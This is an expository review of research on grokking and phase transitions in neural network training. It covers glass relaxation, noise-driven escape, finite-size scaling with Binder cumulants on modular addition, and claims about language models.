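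Softmax changes the result because it forces each position's attention weights to add up to one, so the head attends to all positions equally by default. The action then has two minima, one for equal attention and one for copying. At about 300 sequences, the copying minimum becomes the lower one, and the loss drops abruptly in a first-order transition.

Lavie and colleagues conclude that growing fluctuations could warn of a second-order transition, but that the onset of copying under softmax is intrinsically unpredictable. The second claim seems too strong, because in a first-order transition the new valley exists before it becomes the deepest. A network that starts with a copying solution might therefore keep it when trained on less data than a new network needs to find it, and this would reveal the copying phase in advance.

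Networks trained in the ordinary way matched the theory closely, although the published results for linear attention include only the runs that reached the lowest minimum. The theory assumes very wide embeddings, long sequences, strong noise and random tokens. It describes how learning depends on the amount of data, not when learning happens within a run. On a different task, Gopalani and Hu found that the loss plateaued during training even when they removed softmax. A continuous onset as the amount of data increases is compatible with abrupt learning within each run.

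### A critical time for local rules

In *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022) treat training time as the control parameter of a phase transition. In their model, a linear classifier learns to separate two classes of points with a gap between them. In the one-dimensional version, it learns only the position of a boundary, which approaches its final value exponentially.

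Suppose the gap runs from −0.01 to 0.01, the nearest positive training example is at 0.11, and the boundary drifts down towards zero. Training error reaches zero when the boundary passes 0.11. Test error reaches zero when it passes 0.01, which takes another 2.4 units of time. Just before that moment *t*\*, test error is proportional to *t*\* − *t*, so the critical exponent is 1. If each class instead fills a ball in *D* dimensions, test error is proportional to

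(*t*\* − *t*)^((*D* + 1)/2).

In five dimensions the exponent is 3, so halving the remaining time cuts the error by a factor of eight. The error therefore falls more and more slowly as it approaches zero, rather than dropping suddenly.

Cellular automata follow local rules, in which each cell depends only on its neighbours. This lets Žunkovič and Ilievski reduce a learning problem on infinitely long strings to separating two classes in a few dimensions. The learned boundary doesn't always end up in the gap between the classes, because its final position depends on the training sample. With two examples per class and no regularisation, the chance that it lands there is about 20% if the gap extends 0.1 on each side of zero, and 73% if it extends 0.5.

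They call the point where error reaches zero a second-order phase transition. The formula resembles one, but nothing changes phase in the sense of Landau's example. The boundary moves smoothly throughout, and the test error has a kink only because there is nothing left to misclassify once the boundary enters the gap. In the one-dimensional example, test error is already below 5% when training error reaches zero, so the long period of near-chance test error that defines grokking is missing.

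### Waiting to escape from a metastable state

A first-order transition can cause a delay within a run if a network gets stuck in the wrong valley. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* tests this idea on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear function between them. With weight decay and at least three layers, each feature of the data can have two valleys, one where the network has learned the feature and one where the network ignores it.

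The experiment used two features. To trap a network, the researchers took its starting weights from a run with stronger weight decay, where it had kept only one feature. They then trained it with weaker weight decay, under which learning both features was the better solution. The network continued with one feature for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the second. Networks with ordinary random starting weights needed about 10 epochs.

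What frees the network is the randomness of training on small batches. By analogy with the rate at which heat drives a chemical reaction, the time *τ* to escape should follow

ln *τ* = ln *τ*₀ + *k B*/*η*,

where *B* is the batch size, *η* is the learning rate, and *τ*₀ and *k* are constants. If escape takes 100 times *τ*₀, doubling the batch size makes it take 10,000 times *τ*₀. When the researchers varied the learning rate tenfold, the logarithm of the escape time followed a straight line closely (*R*² = 0.991). They kept the batch size at 64, so they tested only half of the prediction. The slope also implied a barrier of 0.15, about 50 times the lowest barrier they had calculated. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in which the network's 170 weights can move.

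This clearly shows that a trap can produce a late, sudden improvement, but it doesn't show that networks which grok are in one. Grokking networks start from random weights, which avoided the trap here. Nanda and colleagues' network also grokked even though they used the whole training set at every step, which removes batch noise. Noise-driven escape can't explain that run unless something else pushed the network over a barrier.

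### Grokking as the relaxation of a glass

A system can also change slowly without any barrier. When a liquid cools very fast, its molecules get stuck in a disordered arrangement, called a glass, and then move slowly towards a more stable one. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* that grokking works like this. In their analogy, training loss corresponds to energy, memorisation to the rapid cooling, and generalisation to the slow relaxation afterwards.

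To test the idea, they measured entropy, the natural logarithm of the volume of weight space that gives a particular training loss and test accuracy. An entropy difference of 10 means one kind of solution takes up about 22,000 times as much volume as another. They used a sampling method that steers a network away from states it has already visited, so it covers both rare and common states. The networks were one-layer transformers, and the three tasks used arithmetic modulo 67, with half of each table used for training.

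On the two tasks that grok, *x* + *y* and *x*² + *y*, they found no entropy barrier between memorising and generalising solutions at low training loss. The most common solutions at a given low loss generalised much better than the ones ordinary training had reached, as the glass account predicts for a system that has cooled too fast. On a third task, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, even the most common solutions failed to generalise. Relaxing towards them therefore wouldn't help, which would explain why Power's group saw no late improvement on the same polynomial.

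They think generalisation is delayed because gradients become tiny once the training loss is low, so the weights barely move. If so, better exploration should shorten the delay. Zhang and colleagues built an optimiser called WanD that adds noise and pushes the network away from loss levels it has already visited. On modular addition, it generalised after about 2,000 steps, roughly as fast as a standard optimiser, but with almost no gap between training and test accuracy. The weight norm rose to about 175 during the run, so generalisation didn't require shrinking the weights. However, WanD is sensitive to its settings and becomes unstable near the point of generalisation.

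Zhang and colleagues say their results overturn the claim that grokking is a first-order transition, because they found no barrier and because the test accuracy of the most common solutions changes continuously with training loss. Neither finding is conclusive. They sorted solutions only by training loss and test accuracy, so they could have missed a barrier that depends on another property of the weights. Any finite network should also produce a continuous curve. Even in a very large system, a first-order transition can look continuous when plotted against some variables. As ice melts, the share of liquid jumps with temperature but rises continuously with the energy added, and training loss corresponds to the energy.

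The disagreement with Rubin's group is smaller than it looks, because Rubin's theory compares networks that have finished training under different settings, while the glass account describes how one network approaches its final state under fixed settings. The final state could change abruptly as the amount of data increases, even if each network relaxes towards its own final state slowly and without crossing a barrier.

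The glass account and the escape model conflict over whether a barrier holds the network back. On modular addition, the evidence favours slow relaxation. The restricted loss measured by Nanda and colleagues fell for thousands of epochs before test performance improved, whereas a trapped network should show little lasting progress until it escapes. But slow progress alone doesn't show that the network behaves like a glass. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) notes that the entropy measurements don't describe the dynamics directly, and adds measures of how far the weights move, how similar separate copies of a network are, and how complex a path the weights follow. Whether the final state itself jumps is a separate question, and testing it requires systems of several sizes, as in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026).

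## Testing for a phase transition in trained networks

A crossover can look just like a phase transition at one size, but the two differ as the system grows. Suppose that two systems have an order parameter that rises from 10% to 90% of its final value as the share of data used for training goes from 35.6% to 44.4%. In one system, the rise is equally wide at every size. In the other, the width is inversely proportional to the size:

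| System size | Width of the rise in a crossover | Width of the rise in a transition |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.8 points | 8.8 points |
| 400 | 8.8 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,600 | 8.8 points | 0.55 points |

At size 100, the two curves are identical. Physicists tell such cases apart by comparing systems of several sizes, a method called finite-size scaling. A few groups have tried it on grokking.

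### How finite-size scaling works

The size variable has to enlarge a system without turning it into a different kind of system. In a crystal, it can be the number of atoms along one edge, *L*. Researchers measure the order parameter *m* at many values of the control parameter *f*, then repeat this at other sizes. Near a continuous transition, theory predicts

*m* = *L*^(−*β*/*ν*) *F*[(*f* − *f*\_c) *L*^(1/*ν*)],

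where *f*\_c is the critical value, *β* and *ν* are critical exponents, and *F* is the same function at every size. After rescaling, the curves for all sizes should therefore fall on top of each other, which physicists call data collapse.

To find *f*\_c, they use the Binder cumulant:

*U* = 1 − ⟨*m*⁴⟩ / (3⟨*m*²⟩²).

The angle brackets stand for averages over repeated measurements. Multiplying every *m* by the same number leaves *U* unchanged, so the factor *L*^(−*β*/*ν*) cancels. At *f* = *f*\_c, the expression in square brackets is zero for every size, so *U* has the same value at every size and the curves of *U* against *f* cross there.

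The next step is to check the fluctuations by measuring the susceptibility, a scaled variance of *m* that peaks near the transition. At a continuous transition, the peak keeps growing as a power of the system's size, whereas in a crossover it levels off. The distance between the peak and *f*\_c should also shrink in proportion to *L*^(−1/*ν*), a relation that *Probing Criticality Using GMM-Based Potentials* (2026) uses on a lattice model. *Frustration without Glass* (2026) rejects a crossover in another physical model because a stable crossing, a growing and narrowing peak, and data collapse occur together.

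It makes sense to ask whether the transition is first-order or continuous only after that. At a first-order transition, two phases coexist, so measurements should cluster around two values. *U* can also become strongly negative. For example, if 10% of measurements give *m* = 1 and the rest give 0, *U* is −2.3.

The method can work on neural networks. In *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026), a student network learns from a teacher, with step size as the control parameter. The Binder curves for different network sizes cross at one step size and collapse onto a single curve after rescaling.

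### Modular addition at many sizes

Bi, Zhang and colleagues applied these steps to grokking in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. Their size variable is the modulus *p*, and their control parameter is the share of the addition table used for training. They chose *p* over the number of parameters because increasing *p* enlarges the task while the network stays the same. They used only prime moduli because other moduli would add structure to the task.

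For the order parameter, they recorded a two-layer transformer's hidden states on held-out pairs and found the directions in which those states varied most. They then calculated

*m* = ln(variance in the five leading directions / variance in all the others).

*m* is 0 if the leading five account for half the variance and 2.9 if they account for 95%. It rises when a network concentrates its representation in a few features, and it doesn't depend on whether the network's answers are right. Bi and colleagues averaged it over the last 1,000 steps of each run.

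| | First sweep | Denser sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Share of the table used for training | 10 values, from 15% to 80% | 11 values, from 36% to 46% |
| Seeds per setting | 50 | 50 |
| Where the Binder curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| Advantage of the transition model (ΔAIC) | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest *U*, extrapolated to infinite *p* | 0.00 ± 0.16 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

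As *p* increased, *m* rose more steeply, and the Binder curves crossed near the same fraction with no significant drift. The two estimates of that fraction are compatible because they differ by less than the spread of the crossings in the first sweep.

The model comparison used the peak of the susceptibility, which they calculated from the variance between seeds. They fitted a power law, which grows forever, and a saturating curve, *a*(1 − e^(−*bp*)), which levels off. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) scores a model by its fit and penalises extra parameters. Both models have two parameters, so for *n* data points the difference is simply

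ΔAIC = *n* ln(squared error of the saturating curve / squared error of the power law).

With one peak per prime, the saturating curve's squared error was about 2.4 times the power law's in the first sweep and 16 times in the denser one. The first sweep also favoured the power law for subtraction, by 9.2, and multiplication, by 8.7.

The evidence is mixed on whether the transition is continuous or first-order. Results from the first sweep somewhat favoured a continuous transition. In the denser sweep, *U* became negative at the two largest primes, as it can at a first-order transition. But the seeds near the critical fraction formed one cluster, rather than the two that coexisting phases should produce. Bi and colleagues leave the question open.

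Testing for hysteresis might help settle whether the transition is first-order. If it is, a network that has grokked might keep its solution at training-data fractions where a new network fails to find it.

### Limits of the addition result

These measurements compare networks at the end of training, so they test for the kind of transition Rubin's theory describes, not whether the late jump during a single run is a phase transition.

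Results at the end of training may also not be comparable across table sizes. All runs stopped after at most 40,000 steps of 512 examples. With 40% of the table used for training, that limit allows about 18,000 passes through the training data at *p* = 53, but only about 325 at *p* = 397. Because slightly less data can greatly delay generalisation, part of the boundary could come from the step limit, which separates networks that grokked in time from networks that would have grokked later.

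The saturating curve is also a weak alternative to compare with the power law. It rises in proportion to *p* at first and then more slowly, so it can never grow faster than *p*. If the peaks grew faster than that over the tested range, the power law would fit better even if the peaks levelled off at larger primes. An S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then saturates would have been a harder test.

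The order parameter has a less obvious problem, which is that the zero point of *m* is partly a matter of choice and *U* depends on it. Multiplying every *m* by a constant leaves *U* unchanged, but adding a constant changes it. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, *U* is 0 if the mean is 0 and 0.43 if the mean is 2. Comparing the average variance per direction, instead of the total, would add about 3.2 to every score in a network with 128 directions, which could move the crossings or remove them. Bi and colleagues found that counting three leading directions instead of five gave similar results, while counting ten weakened the separation. This is reassuring, but it tests only one part of the definition.

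The design also limits the conclusion in two ways. The network's width was fixed at 128, so it might run out of capacity at much larger primes, which would change the problem. All 50 seeds at a given setting also shared one random split of the table, so averaging over them can't remove effects specific to that split.

Finally, the data collapse failed. Estimates of 1/*ν* ranged from 0.5 to 3.0, depending on the sizes compared. A fourfold increase in *p* would halve the width of the transition if 1/*ν* were 0.5, but reduce it by a factor of 64 if 1/*ν* were 3.0. The largest prime was only 7.5 times the smallest, which is probably too narrow a range to estimate the exponent more precisely.

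The steepening with *p* is still good evidence of something more than a steep curve at one size, because it is visible in the data before any fitting. I am much less confident that the steepening continues without limit.

### Treating training time as the control parameter

In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the jump over training time more directly. They trained two-layer networks with 500 hidden neurons on half the addition table and again used *p* as the size variable. For each of seven moduli, they recorded when each run reached 50% test accuracy, then divided the spread of these times by their average. This relative spread shrank in proportion to *p*^(−1/*ν*), with *ν* = 1.40, so doubling *p* cut it by about 39%. After rescaling, the average test curves from 350 runs fell onto a common curve.

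This addresses the main gap in Bi's experiment, but runs can become more alike without a phase transition. A larger table has more training pairs, and averages over more pairs vary less. If a run's timing depended on such an average, its relative spread would shrink roughly as 1/*p*, faster than the measured rate.

Chen and colleagues also estimated *ν* using the renormalisation group, a method that merges neighbouring parts of a system and tracks how the interactions change. Neurons have no natural neighbours, so the researchers arranged them on a line with strongly interacting neurons close together, then merged them in pairs. This gave *ν* = 1.44, close to the direct estimate, and four other exponents also agreed within 10%.

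The striking agreement depends on several choices. The closest neurons on the line interacted only about twice as strongly as the most distant ones, so "distance" means little. The order parameter, the sum of squared weights, is well above zero on both sides of the jump. Its fluctuations peaked at epoch 118, but the researchers centred their analysis on epoch 145, when test accuracy rose fastest. A different centre would change the exponents they fitted against time.

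Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, varied the size of the network from about 6,600 to 115,000 parameters. At each point in training, Wang placed the network's gradients on an artificial graph, let large values spill over to their neighbours, and measured how far each cascade spread. The size of the largest cascade grew in proportion to *N*^*D*, where *N* is the number of parameters. In networks trained on addition modulo 59, *D* fell from 1.12 before grokking to 0.92 after it, but stayed above 1 in runs that never grokked.

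*D* therefore distinguishes the two stages of training, and its values began to differ between successful and unsuccessful runs 100–200 epochs before the jump. But a change in *D* doesn't show that the jump becomes sharper in larger networks. In a companion paper, *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026), *D* rose instead of falling. That experiment used XOR, a task with four possible inputs and no separate test set, so it couldn't show delayed generalisation.

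### Claims about language models

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a character-level transformer with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare's text, using five seeds. They generated text throughout training and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. Around epochs 230–250, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked, then fell sharply. The loss curves showed no comparable change.

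They used only one model size, so this can't distinguish a transition from a crossover. They list finite-size scaling as future work.

One of their main signs of a phase transition also has a simpler explanation. They counted correct and incorrect words in windows of 21 words and divided the variance of each count by its mean. Rare, independent events would give a ratio of 1, and they interpreted lower ratios as hidden regularity. During training, the ratio for correct words fell from about 1, while the ratio for incorrect words rose towards 1. Independent events would show the same pattern if correct words became common and incorrect words became rare.

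But a window holds only 21 words. If each is correct with probability *q*, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − *q* for correct words and *q* for incorrect ones. As *q* rises from 10% to 90%, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9. So the first ratio falls below the second whenever a model learns to spell, even if it learns gradually. This doesn't explain the brief disturbance around epoch 240 or the increase in word length.

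*Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (Sun and Haghighat, 2025) studied larger models, all from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The control parameter was the sampling temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks each token. At a temperature of about 1.2, models of every size switched from meaningful text to nonsense. Sun and Haghighat describe this as a second-order transition.

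This may be a transition in how trained models generate text, but it isn't a transition in what they learn. Sun and Haghighat use a physical model in which each token is a site on a lattice, so the natural measure of system size is the length of the text, which they kept at 1,024 tokens. They also report a threshold at about 7 billion parameters, above which a measure of similarity between tokens behaved differently in the nonsense phase. They tested only six model sizes, so this could be a gradual change between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

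Other work uses the language of phase transitions with even less variation in size. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one and likens a 45% drop in the dimension of their legal reasoning to a physical transition. A difference between two sizes is not enough to establish a threshold. *Latent Object Permanence* (2026) proposes the finite-size formula for language models, with the number of parameters as the size variable. Its models range from 1.5 to 30 billion parameters but come from different families, so differences in training and architecture could be mistaken for effects of size.

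### What a test of an emergent ability would need

Emergent abilities appear as the number of parameters increases, so the number of parameters is the control parameter, and a finite-size test needs a different size variable. The best candidate is the size of the task, such as the number of facts or rules a model has to learn. Researchers could plot success against the number of parameters per fact and check whether the rise happens over a narrower range as the number of facts grows.

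Alternatively, the control parameter could be the amount of relevant training data and the size variable the size of the model, but the test would have to vary the two separately. Wei and colleagues point out that many language-model families use the same number of training examples at every size, so published results from those families can't be used for this test. Bi's objection also applies, since enlarging a model may change how it learns as well as how much it can hold.

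The order parameter is harder to choose. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that density works for boiling water, but nobody has a comparable list of order parameters for large networks. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) argues that the order parameter should measure a structure the model has learned, and that several tasks that rely on this structure should improve together. For copying, the order parameter could be the share of attention that goes to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token.

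Lubana and colleagues come closest to a usable test. They trained transformers on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which properties each entity can have. The models began to improve on several narrower tasks once they had learned the grammar and rules. Lubana and colleagues compare this to percolation, in which adding links to a graph suddenly connects much of it. In a random graph that links *n* entities to *k* properties, a large connected cluster appears after about √(*nk*) links. With 1,000 entities and 4,000 properties, that is about 2,000 of the 4 million possible links.

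Percolation is a true phase transition, and the number of entities and properties is a natural size variable. The model predicted how the point of emergence would shift when the researchers changed the structure of the data. A finite-size test would go further by checking whether the improvement becomes sharper as the language grows.

Such a test would need many seeds at every setting, because both the Binder cumulant and the search for two clusters depend on the variation between runs. Bi's two sweeps used up to 9,800 small networks for addition alone. Baherwani's group studied Pythia models with ten seeds per size, which is far too few to measure a fourth moment reliably. For now, the test is practical only in small models trained on artificial tasks.
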